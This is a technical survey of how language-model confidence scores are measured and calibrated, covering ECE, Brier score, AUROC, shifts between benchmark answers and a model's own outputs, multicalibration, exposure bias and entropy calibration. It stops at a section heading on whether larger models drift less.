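# Calibration of language-model confidence on a model's own outputs and on fixed benchmarks

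## What calibration means and why it depends on a distribution

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a large language model if each of its answers has a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that a user can read as the probability that the answer is right. The score is calibrated if about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, about 30% of those scored 0.3, and so on.

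Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, stated the condition for classifiers in a form that later work on language models has kept. Let Y be the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let S be the confidence. Then S is calibrated when

E[Y | S] = S.

A score is calibrated if, among all answers that share it, the average correctness equals the score. Correctness is usually yes or no, but long answers can be partly right, so *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets it range from 0 to 1. The formula doesn't specify which collection of questions and answers to average over, and the same score can be calibrated on one collection and badly miscalibrated on another.

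### Measuring calibration, and what it leaves out

No finite test can check the condition at every value of S. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of them, and compare the share of right answers in each bin with the average confidence there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

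If a model gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9 and four are right, its accuracy in that bin is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. If it gives five more with a confidence of 0.6 and two are right, its accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean of (S − Y)², so a right answer at 0.9 costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81, while at 0.6 the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. Over the same ten answers they add up to 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. Lower is better for both measures. The Brier score also splits into two parts:

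E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − E[Y | S])²] + E[Var(Y | S)].

The first part measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated score. The second measures how mixed right and wrong answers are at each level of confidence, and it shrinks only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example, the two parts are 0.025 and 0.20.

Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is separate from calibration and is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect ranking. The ten answers above contain 24 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence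 in 12 of them, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 0.71 with ties counted as half.

Suppose we replace the scores with a confidence of 0.6 for all ten answers, because six of the ten are right. The new scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which four answers to distrust.

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
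| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The middle row sets each group's scores to that group's accuracy. ECE cannot distinguish this row from the bottom one, which is why *CALIBER* (2026) also reports AUROC and the Brier score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) shows the same limitation in a simulation of 100,000 questions, where giving every question the same score produced a perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC no better than chance.

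A guesser who knows none of the answers but states calibrated confidence can get a better Brier score than some real models. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 commercial models, including questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses at random on every question and always states 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

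Both error measures also depend on accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every answer gets the same confidence c and a share a of the answers is right, then ECE is |a − c| and the Brier score is c² + a(1 − 2c). Two models that give every answer 100% confidence will thus have ECEs of 0.4 and 0.1 if their accuracies are 60% and 90%, even though neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

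### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model does not come with one confidence. Researchers extract it in four main ways.

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For answers of several tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. Strictly, this number measures how likely the model is to write those words. A model may be certain that the first American president was Washington and still divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that in mathematical reasoning, single-token probabilities can also saturate near their limit, and that patterns over the whole chain of reasoning give a more reliable signal.

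Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a second method, which they called P(True). They sampled an answer from the model, showed the model the question and that answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". The wording of the answer matters less with this method because the probability is for a true-or-false verdict.

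A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works on commercial models whose internal probabilities are unavailable, and the percentages tend to be high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79% across six question sets and 11 models.

The fourth source is agreement among samples. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives its most common answer six times, its confidence in that answer is 0.6. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this definition and matches answers by meaning, because exact string matching would count two phrasings of the same answer as a disagreement.

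The four scores can differ greatly on the same model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, had models rate every option of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, before training to follow instructions, P(True) had an ECE of 0.02 and the stated percentage had an ECE of 0.46. Calling a model "well calibrated" therefore means little unless the score is specified.

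A tester can adjust a miscalibrated score afterwards, and the best-known method is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw number, a logit, for each possible output and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before that conversion. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. The tester picks T using held-out questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% this way, without changing any of its predictions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which fits T on 1,000 trivia questions, states that the method leaves AUROC unchanged, but this is guaranteed only for two-way choices. With three or more options, the top probability depends on all the logits, so a new T can change how questions rank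 by confidence.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out questions and the later test questions come from the same distribution. This assumption is often reasonable for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but it needs more careful checking for a model that writes its own answers.

### Questions from q, answers from r

A test draws a question x from a distribution q(x) and an answer y to that question from a distribution r(y | x), so the pair has probability q(x) r(y | x). The condition E[Y | S] = S concerns averages over this joint distribution, where capital Y is still the verdict on the answer. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) formally defines calibration over a population, and calibration is undefined without one.

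Changing q alone can break calibration. Suppose a model attaches a confidence of 0.7 to every answer, and gets 90% of trivia questions and 50% of logic puzzles right. On an even mixture it is right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated. If four-fifths of the questions are puzzles, accuracy drops to 58%, although the model and its confidence score are unchanged. Michael and colleagues found that real models were overconfident on logic questions from the law school admission test and, with one exception, underconfident on easier science and reading questions. When they asked for a person's age at death to within a year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. An average over a mixed test can hide poorly calibrated groups. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one model had an ECE of 0.045 on all Portuguese test cases and 0.312 on those about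 dates and times, though ECE runs somewhat high in small groups.

The answer distribution r, which depends on where the answers come from, matters just as much. A reference distribution is a source of questions, answers or text that does not depend on the model under test. For example, one of Michael and colleagues' question sets supplied ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, and the models only rated them, so accuracy was 52% whichever model did the rating. A self-distribution is what the model itself produces for given prompts under stated sampling settings, in which case r is the model.

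A benchmark with supplied answers fixes both q and r, so retraining the model can change only S. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU test, for example, instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised ECE by 13 percentage points on average. The questions and options stayed the same, so the whole rise must come from the scores. When the model answers freely, retraining changes both S and r, because new weights change which answers appear. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature has the same effect. Sampling temperature is the same divisor T, applied while the model is choosing its next token. Sarfati and colleagues raised it in steps from 0.2 to 2.0 on a forecasting model. Agreement among the samples fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. As a confidence score, agreement would have gone from far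 too high to slightly too low, even though the weights and questions stayed the same. The best temperature also depends on the model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026) reports best temperatures from 1.0 to 2.0 for models that describe in words what another model's internal activations contain.

Under a self-distribution, where answers are freely sampled, a question has a success rate rather than a single outcome. The success rate is the share of sampled answers that are right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence in one response from confidence that the model will solve the question. If the model solves a question seven times in ten, a confidence of 0.7 for the question is exactly right. Measured against single responses, that confidence still has an average Brier score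 of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which comes from the variance of the outcomes and not from miscalibration.

### Where the model's own output gets in

A measurement can take its questions, its answers, or the text before each token from the model's own distribution. The last is the easiest to overlook. Every token probability is conditional on the preceding text, which is someone else's writing on a fixed test but includes the model's own earlier words during generation. Entropy calibration compares a model's uncertainty in these two situations. The preceding text has a large effect even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang changed only the prompt before each answer and found that average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had produced the answer. Confidence was mostly too low for the accuracy after the bare question, and too high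 after the original prompt in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

In a multiple-choice test, the model has very little influence on the distribution. The exam's writers chose the questions and the candidate answers, and *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out that the model's probability has to fall within the listed options. If the tester scores every option, r is a pure reference distribution. If the tester scores only the option the model ranks highest, which is common, the model selects which answers are scored, though from a short list it did not write.

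When a model freely answers fixed questions, q stays the same but r comes from the model. Semantic calibration applies to this setting and means that a model's sampled answers are right as often as they recur. Self-assessment is also harder here. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model was well calibrated when judging benchmark answers true or false. When it judged its own samples without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it gave to an answer being true, was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. They suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, where judging is hardest, or that the model is too sure of what it wrote. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped considerably.

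When a model also chooses the questions in a loop, each round changes both q and r. For example, the model might write practice problems, answer them and continue with the ones on which it scores itself highly. A high average confidence could then mean that the model has improved or that it has drifted toward problems that are easy for it, and an ECE measured on an earlier benchmark cannot distinguish the two.

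The choice of distribution matters in practice because developers act on a model's confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes confidence in a specific answer as the guide to accepting and ranking outputs. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) removes low-confidence claims from a model's own long answers and trains the model on pairs of its outputs that differ in how well calibrated their confidence is. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) uses the model's own generations as training data, each ending in a stated confidence. If a developer filters answers with a confidence cutoff of 0.8, the remaining answers form a distribution that no benchmark sampled, and training the model on them shifts its later answers to yet another distribution.

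## When calibration carries over from one distribution to another

Developers who test a confidence score on a benchmark usually want to use it on answers the model writes itself. The benchmark result carries over if, among answers with the same confidence, those the model tends to write are correct as often as the rest. This condition follows from an identity that also gives the size of the error when the condition fails.

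### The density-ratio identity

Let P be the reference distribution over question-answer pairs, and let Q be the self-distribution. The density ratio w = Q/P is how many times as often a pair occurs in the model's own output as in the reference set. The residual R = Y − S is the outcome Y minus the confidence S. A calibrated score has an average residual of zero at every confidence level, and a negative average means overconfidence.

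The derivation needs three assumptions. A given answer to a given question must get the same verdict under P and Q, it must get the same confidence, and P must include every pair that the model can write. Then, for any confidence bin b, an average under Q is an average under P in which each pair counts w times:

E_Q[R | b] = E_P[wR | b] / E_P[w | b].

By the definition of covariance, E_P[wR | b] equals E_P[R | b] · E_P[w | b] + Cov_P(R, w | b). Dividing by E_P[w | b] gives

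E_Q[R | b] = E_P[R | b] + Cov_P(R, w | b) / E_P[w | b].

The left side is the miscalibration on the model's own answers, and E_P[R | b] is the miscalibration on the benchmark. If the benchmark miscalibration is zero, calibration carries over exactly when the covariance is zero, meaning that within a bin, what the model tends to write is uncorrelated with whether it is right.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them are right. Of the 40 that sound familiar, 24 are right, compared with 56 of the other 60. Now suppose the model writes familiar-sounding answers three times as readily.

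| Answers at confidence 0.8 | On the benchmark | Right | Weight w | In the model's output | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar-sounding | 40 | 24 | 3 | 120 | 72 |
| Others | 60 | 56 | 1 | 60 | 56 |
| All | 100 | 80 | | 180 | 128 |

Accuracy falls to 128/180 = 0.711, although each answer keeps the same score and verdict. The identity gives the same result. The average residual is −0.2 for familiar-sounding answers and +0.133 for the others, so the covariance is 0.4 × 3 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 1 × 0.133 = −0.16. Dividing this by the average weight of 1.8 gives −0.089, which is the drop from 0.8 to 0.711. Only the relative weights matter, because a common factor cancels.

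If the model favored the other kind three to one, accuracy would rise to 192/220 = 0.873 and the same score would be underconfident. Lowering the confidence of these answers to 0.711 to fit the model's own output would make the score too low on the benchmark.

The shift has an upper limit because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In this bin the standard deviation is 0.4 for the verdict and 0.98 for the weight, so accuracy can shift by at most 0.4 × 0.98/1.8 = 0.22. If the weight varies little within each bin, the model's calibration on its own outputs must therefore be close to its calibration on the benchmark.

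The condition holds by construction in one common setting. Suppose a multiple-choice test scores all k options of every question, the confidence in an option is the probability the model assigns to it, and the model answers by sampling from those probabilities. An option makes up a share 1/k of the reference pairs for its question and a share S of the model's answers, so w = kS. Options with the same confidence therefore have the same weight, so at each confidence level the weight has zero covariance with any other variable. With three or more options, changing the sampling temperature can break this, because options with the same confidence can then have different weights. The condition is also not guaranteed when the confidence is a separate judgment such as P(True), which fits the gap that Kadavath and colleagues found between benchmark answers and the model's own samples.

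### Answers that the reference set does not contain

The assumption most likely to fail is that P includes everything the model can write. A benchmark supplies a few answers to each question, while a model can produce any string. Grouping answers by meaning helps, but the model can still give a wrong answer that no benchmark author thought of. For that answer, P is zero and w is undefined.

Let ε be the share of the model's answers in a bin that the reference set lacks. Then

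E_Q[R | b] = (1 − ε) × (the identity's value) + ε × (mean residual of the missing answers),

and the reference data contain no information about the last factor. If a fifth of the model's answers at confidence 0.8 are missing from the benchmark, and the rest behave as in the example, accuracy could be anywhere from 0.569 to 0.769. As *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) puts the general point, without sufficient overlap nobody can consistently estimate the error on the new distribution unless they make further assumptions.

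Reweighting the reference data does not correct for responses missing from it. *RL-PLUS* (2025) derives the resulting bias for language models trained on responses from an outside source. The standard reweighted estimate of average reward omits exactly what the missing responses would contribute. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the estimated accuracy is too low by the share of the model's output that is right but missing from the data.

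When the two distributions overlap only slightly, a few examples get enormous weights. The usual measure of how much usable data remains is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the worked example it is 77 out of 100. If one answer out of 100 had a weight of 1,000 and the others a weight of 1, it would be about 1.2. *Mandoline* (2021) shows this effect with 10,000 synthetic examples from each of two populations. One feature was present in every target example but very few source examples, and a classifier that estimated the weights put most of the weight on those few source examples. When the feature was rare enough in the source, the reweighted estimate was worse than the uncorrected one.

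Weights for text easily become this extreme because they multiply over tokens. If a model is 10% more likely than the reference source to write each of 100 tokens, the weight w is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the same skew when developers fine-tune a model on fixed expert demonstrations. They rewrite the demonstrations before training to bring them closer to the model's own output.

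### Inherited error, composition shift and residual shift

A filter is a simpler case than a model that writes freely, because everything that passes the filter was already in the input. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives the identity for this case. If A is 1 for an item that passes and 0 for one that doesn't, the density ratio is proportional to A, and the correction term becomes Cov(R, A | b) / Pr(A = 1 | b). In the paper's example, 1,000 candidates have a score of about 0.10 and 100 of them are positive, so the score is calibrated. The filter keeps 200 candidates, 40 of them positive. The covariance is 0.02 and the pass rate is 0.2, so the average residual rises by 0.10, and 20% of the kept candidates are positive, twice the rate their score predicts.

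They then added up the error over all bins and split it into three parts. Here p_b and q_b are the shares of answers in bin b before and after the change of distribution, and r_b and r′_b are the average residuals there before and after. The split works for any change of distribution, so the worked example can illustrate it with one more bin, made up of 100 benchmark answers with a confidence of 0.5, of which 40 are right. The model writes each of these a fifth as readily as the "other" answers above. The 0.8 bin then holds half of the benchmark answers and nine-tenths of the model's output.

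| Part | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | Σ p_b r_b | −0.05 |
| Composition shift | Σ (q_b − p_b) r_b | +0.04 |
| Residual shift | Σ q_b (r′_b − r_b) | −0.08 |
| Average residual on the new distribution | Σ q_b r′_b | −0.09 |

Inherited error was already present on the benchmark, and a developer can correct it there. Composition shift occurs when answers move between bins that already had different errors. Here it is positive because fewer of the model's answers fall in the badly calibrated 0.5 bin, and it would be zero if every bin had been calibrated. Residual shift is the covariance term summed over bins, and it can appear even when the original score was perfectly calibrated. A developer cannot remove it with a correction that only maps old scores to new ones and is fitted on the original distribution alone.

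The three parts add up to the average signed error, not to the ECE, which averages the absolute errors of the bins. If one of two equally large bins is overconfident by 0.1 and the other is underconfident by 0.1, the average signed error is zero and the ECE is 0.1.

Somani and colleagues give three conditions under which a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection. The most general is that, once the score is known, passing the filter gives no further information about the outcome. This holds if the filter uses only the score and unrelated randomness, so a confidence cutoff preserves calibration if the score was calibrated at every level. Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers to one question, may not preserve calibration, because whether an answer is kept also depends on the other answers' scores. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven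 Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how misleading such selection can be. In its simulated refugee-placement problem, no policy could beat random assignment, but the usual evaluation method reported employment gains of about 60%.

The remaining condition allows the filter to use other information X, provided the score is already the best possible prediction from X. This is very demanding for language models. If X is the full text of the question and answer, it normally determines whether the answer is right, so the score must be 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. If X is a summary, such as the topic, the model's tendency to write an answer must depend only on the topic and chance.

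### A measured case from advertising

The best measurement of residual shift in a working system comes from search advertising rather than language generation. Microsoft's search advertising platform scores each pair of a query and an ad by the probability that the ad is relevant. Relevance labels do not depend on whether anyone sees or clicks the ad, so Somani and colleagues could measure calibration at several stages between the model and the page. In two regions, the ECE was 156 and 185 basis points (1.56% and 1.85%) at the model's output. With the same model, it was 784 and 809 basis points after filters had removed some candidates, just before the auction for ad space.

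Residual shift accounted for nearly all of the error. It contributed −7.5 and −7.0 percentage points to average signed errors of −7.3 and −7.8, respectively, while inherited error and composition shift each contributed less than one point. Ads that passed the filters were relevant less often than their scores predicted, although the same scores had been accurate for the full set of candidates.

To recalibrate the scores, the team fitted an isotonic regression to about 500,000 labeled candidates that had passed the filters and reached the auction in an earlier week. This method finds the best map from old scores to new ones that never reverses their order. In a 20-day randomized test, the map cut the ECE before the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other, to 314 and 234 basis points. The team did not change the model or the filters. Fewer ads appeared, users clicked on a larger share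 of them, and revenue did not change significantly. The correction also affects which ads win later auctions, so the team recommends refitting it periodically.

Researchers tested when calibration transfers in two replays on public data. They used a second model's predictions to select about 10% of the items, and varied that model's inputs. On Criteo advertising data, the average residual moved by 39 to 81 basis points when both models had the same inputs. When the selecting model had inputs that the scoring model lacked, the residual moved by +680 basis points if the researchers favored its highest predictions and −770 if they favored its lowest. On KuaiRand video data, the extra inputs produced shifts of only 88 and 38 basis points. Selecting items with extra information can therefore cause a large error but doesn't always, and the size of the advertising result doesn't predict the size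 of the error for a language model.

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) shows that selection can improve calibration when it is designed to do so. The paper defines selective calibration as calibration among accepted cases only. Its method leaves the model's score unchanged and trains the selector to reject cases where that score is unreliable. On image classification and lung cancer risk, this lowered the paper's calibration error measures by 18–25% compared with standard selection rules such as a confidence cutoff.

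### Multicalibration

A calibration map fitted to the outputs that pass one filter must be refitted for a different filter. Multicalibration offers protection against many shifts at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a fairness requirement, because a score can be accurate on average over a population but wrong about a group within it. A score is multicalibrated for a chosen collection of subgroups, which may overlap, if it is calibrated within every one of them, up to a small tolerance. A typical algorithm finds the combination of subgroup and score level with the largest error, moves those scores to the observed accuracy, and repeats until no large error remains.

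In the worked example, if the collection of groups includes both the familiar-sounding answers and the others, their multicalibrated scores are 0.6 and 0.933 respectively, instead of 0.8 for all. These scores stay calibrated however much more often the model writes familiar-sounding answers, because the shift only changes how many answers fall in each group.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) generalized this by connecting it to reweighting. It replaced subgroups with weighting functions c and required E_P[c · R] to be close to zero for every c in a class, where R is the residual. The density ratio w is a weighting function, so if the class contains w, the average residual under Q is also close to zero. One predictor can then serve many target populations without a new set of weights for each. The paper's main result uses a weaker condition, often called multiaccuracy,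 that does not treat each score level separately. This makes the average prediction right on the new population, but calibration at each confidence level requires full multicalibration.

The guarantee covers only shifts that the class can express. For full multicalibration to carry over, *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) requires that multiplying any function in the class by the density ratio give another function in the class. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, relax this requirement and show that a density ratio close to the class adds an error proportional to its distance from the class. They also show that if a function h in the class generates the shift, a tolerance of α on the old distribution becomes α/E[h] on the new one. A shift onto a subgroup that makes up 1% of the reference set can therefore turn a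 tolerance of 0.001 into an error of 0.1.

If the subgroups are topics, for example, and familiar-sounding answers are equally common in each, then the original score of 0.8 can be calibrated on every topic while answers with that score are only 71.1% accurate on the model's own output. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a real case. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered MMLU questions, and its P(True) scores were multicalibrated over topics. Among computer-security answers with a confidence of 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had seriously considered several answers, and 90.6% otherwise. These percentages imply groups of 34 and 53 answers. If the first group were three times as large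 and the second stayed the same size, accuracy in the bin would drop to about 64%.

They therefore added subgroups based on ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or corrects an earlier claim. Across four benchmarks, this lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% compared with topics alone.

These guarantees also assume that the relation between the inputs and the outcome stays the same. This is safe when the input is the full question and answer, but not when it is only a topic label, because one benchmark's history questions can be much harder than another's. Fedorova and colleagues tested this by moving corrections between benchmarks. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of questions correctly on PopQA, a trivia benchmark, and 83% on MMLU. On MMLU, topic corrections fitted on PopQA gave a Brier score of 0.432, far worse than the 0.233 without correction, while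 those fitted on MMLU itself gave 0.127.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, while corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration worse on GSM8K. Swapping corrections between a Llama and a Qwen model improved both models' calibration on GSMHard. On GSM8K, the Llama correction made little difference to Qwen's calibration, but the Qwen correction made Llama's substantially worse.

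Fedorova and colleagues tried twelve transfers between benchmarks, and in all of them, corrections based only on the reasoning questions did better than corrections based on topics. But when transferred from PopQA to MMLU, the corrections based on reasoning questions gave a Brier score of 0.240, slightly worse than leaving the scores uncorrected.

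## Uncertainty on human text and on generated text

Calibration can also fail to carry over when only the prefix (the text before each token) changes. A model with the right amount of uncertainty after prefixes written by people can have too much or too little after prefixes it generated itself.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

During pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens that precede it in that text, even if its earlier predictions were bad. This is called teacher forcing. In free generation, the model samples each token and adds it to the prefix, so a bad token stays there for all later predictions.

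Suppose that after "The ship was launched in", a model gives a probability of 0.001 to "lemon". Under teacher forcing this has almost no effect, because the model is given the true next word anyway. In free generation, about one sample in a thousand continues from "The ship was launched in lemon". Training text contains very little like this, so the model spreads its probability over many tokens, which makes another odd token more likely.

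Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) lists the early remedies. Scheduled sampling gradually replaces true tokens with the model's own during training, sequence-level training optimizes a score for the whole output, and professor forcing trains the model to behave the same way whether it is given true tokens or its own. Researchers have disputed how large the effect is in open-ended text. A well-known pessimistic argument assumes that every token has an independent chance e of being wrong, so n tokens are all right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors are not independent, because a transformer can attend to what it has already written, and that error rates sometimes fall later in a sequence.

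The mismatch occurs in recent models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student model on text from larger teacher models and found that the student's errors accumulated rapidly once it continued from its own text. The teachers' predictions also drifted as the student's text grew longer.

### Translation models after true and generated prefixes

Machine translation was an early test case because human reference translations let researchers mark individual tokens as right or wrong. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, measured the calibration of six public systems using only true prefixes, so exposure bias could not affect the result. Their version of ECE, which covers all candidate tokens weighted by probability instead of just the top one, ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%, and five of the six systems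 were overconfident. Calibration was especially poor for the end-of-sentence token. When one English–German system predicted that token with a confidence of 0.90–0.95, the sentence ended there only 60% of the time.

Such errors can change the translation itself, because these systems use beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial translations at each step. In Kumar and Sarawagi's example, the right translation is "That's awesome", and a calibrated model gives "That's" a probability of 0.7 as the first word and "It's" 0.3. A slightly miscalibrated model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. In both models, "awesome" follows "That's" with probability 0.6, and "ok" follows "It's" with probability 0.91. The calibrated model therefore scores "That's awesome" at 0.42 and "It's ok" at 0.273, while the miscalibrated model scores them at 0.36 and 0.364 and picks the wrong translation.

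Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, compared calibration after true prefixes and after prefixes the model generated. Their English–German model had an ECE of 1.39% after true prefixes and 15.83% after its own. The error was also much larger after generated prefixes for English–Japanese and Chinese–English.

Exposure bias may not explain all of this increase, because the criterion for a correct token changed along with the prefix. After a true prefix, a token was correct if it matched the next token of the reference. Generated text does not line up with the reference token by token, so Wang and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn the output into the reference and marked the tokens that needed none as correct. This method can mark many tokens wrong in a good translation that uses different words. The density-ratio identity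 requires the same criterion under both distributions, which was not the case here. Overconfidence was also no more common late in a sentence than early, whereas steadily accumulating errors would make it more common later.

During training, label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the right token to all the others, which discourages extreme confidence. It lowered ECE on generated translations from 20.75% to 14.26%. A graduated version, which smoothed most where the model was already confident, lowered it to 5.07%. Translation quality hardly changed. Larger models translated better but were somewhat worse calibrated, except when only the encoder, which reads the source sentence, was enlarged.

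### Entropy calibration

Open-ended text has no reference that could settle whether a token is right. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, therefore compared a model's uncertainty on its own text with its loss on human text. Both are averages of −log p, the surprisal, which is high for text that the model considers unlikely. If p̂ is the model's distribution over texts and p* is the human one, the model is entropy calibrated when

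E_{y∼p̂}[−log p̂(y)] = E_{y∼p*}[−log p̂(y)].

The left side is the model's entropy, and the right side is its log loss. They use the same prompts and model probabilities and differ only in the source of the text. Dividing each side by the number of tokens gives per-token values, in nats if the logarithm is natural.

In the simplest case, a text consists of one word, which people choose to be A 70% of the time and B 30%.

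| Model's probability of A | Entropy on its own text | Log loss on human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.765 |

When the model's probability is 0.6, it is too uncertain, and its entropy is higher than its log loss. At 0.9 it is too certain, and its entropy is lower than its log loss. At the true value of 0.7, the two are equal and log loss is at its lowest. They are also equal at 0.5, because a model that considers all texts equally likely has the same surprisal on every text. Entropy calibration is therefore useful only together with a low log loss. Similarly, a confidence score that is the same for every answer can be calibrated but can't be used to decide which answers to trust.

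*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) derives its definition of entropy calibration from ordinary calibration by replacing right-or-wrong scoring with log loss and averaging over all prompts together. Excess uncertainty on some prompts can therefore cancel excess certainty on others.

Entropy calibration does not depend on whether the text is true. If 70% of human texts on a subject repeat a popular mistake, a model that repeats it in 70% of its own texts can be perfectly entropy calibrated. Testing whether a model's answers are correct as often as they recur across samples is a separate task that requires grading the answers.

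### How a small error grows with length

Braverman and colleagues had each of four models continue human text more than 500 times and measured the uncertainty at the 700th generated word. They reported their results as perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, which is roughly the number of plausible choices for the next word.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text |
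|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM with convolutional word inputs | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on human text, equivalent to about 24 plausible next words, but the largest relative increase on text it generated, to 61. OpenAI had not published GPT-2's test data, so New York Times articles served as the human text.

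Braverman and colleagues also proved how large the gap can get. Suppose the model's log loss is within ε per token of the lowest possible value. Over T tokens, the total divergence between human and model text can then reach εT. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and B differs between two distributions by at most B times the square root of twice their divergence. Applied to surprisal, this gives

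|log loss − entropy| per token ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) · (log M + log(1/ε)/T),

where M is the number of words in the vocabulary. (The proof first mixes a tiny share of random text into the model, so that no surprisal is infinite.) The bound grows with the square root of the length. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 words, it already exceeds log M, the entropy of picking every word at random, so it no longer rules anything out.

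Their example shows that such a gap is possible. The model in it writes like a human but has a 1/T chance at each word of switching permanently to random words. If T is 1,000, this flaw adds at most about 0.001 nats per word to the model's log loss on human text, so a test with teacher forcing would hardly detect it. But 63% of the model's 1,000-word texts switch to random words before the end, and about 37% of all the words it writes are random.

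### Whether larger models drift less

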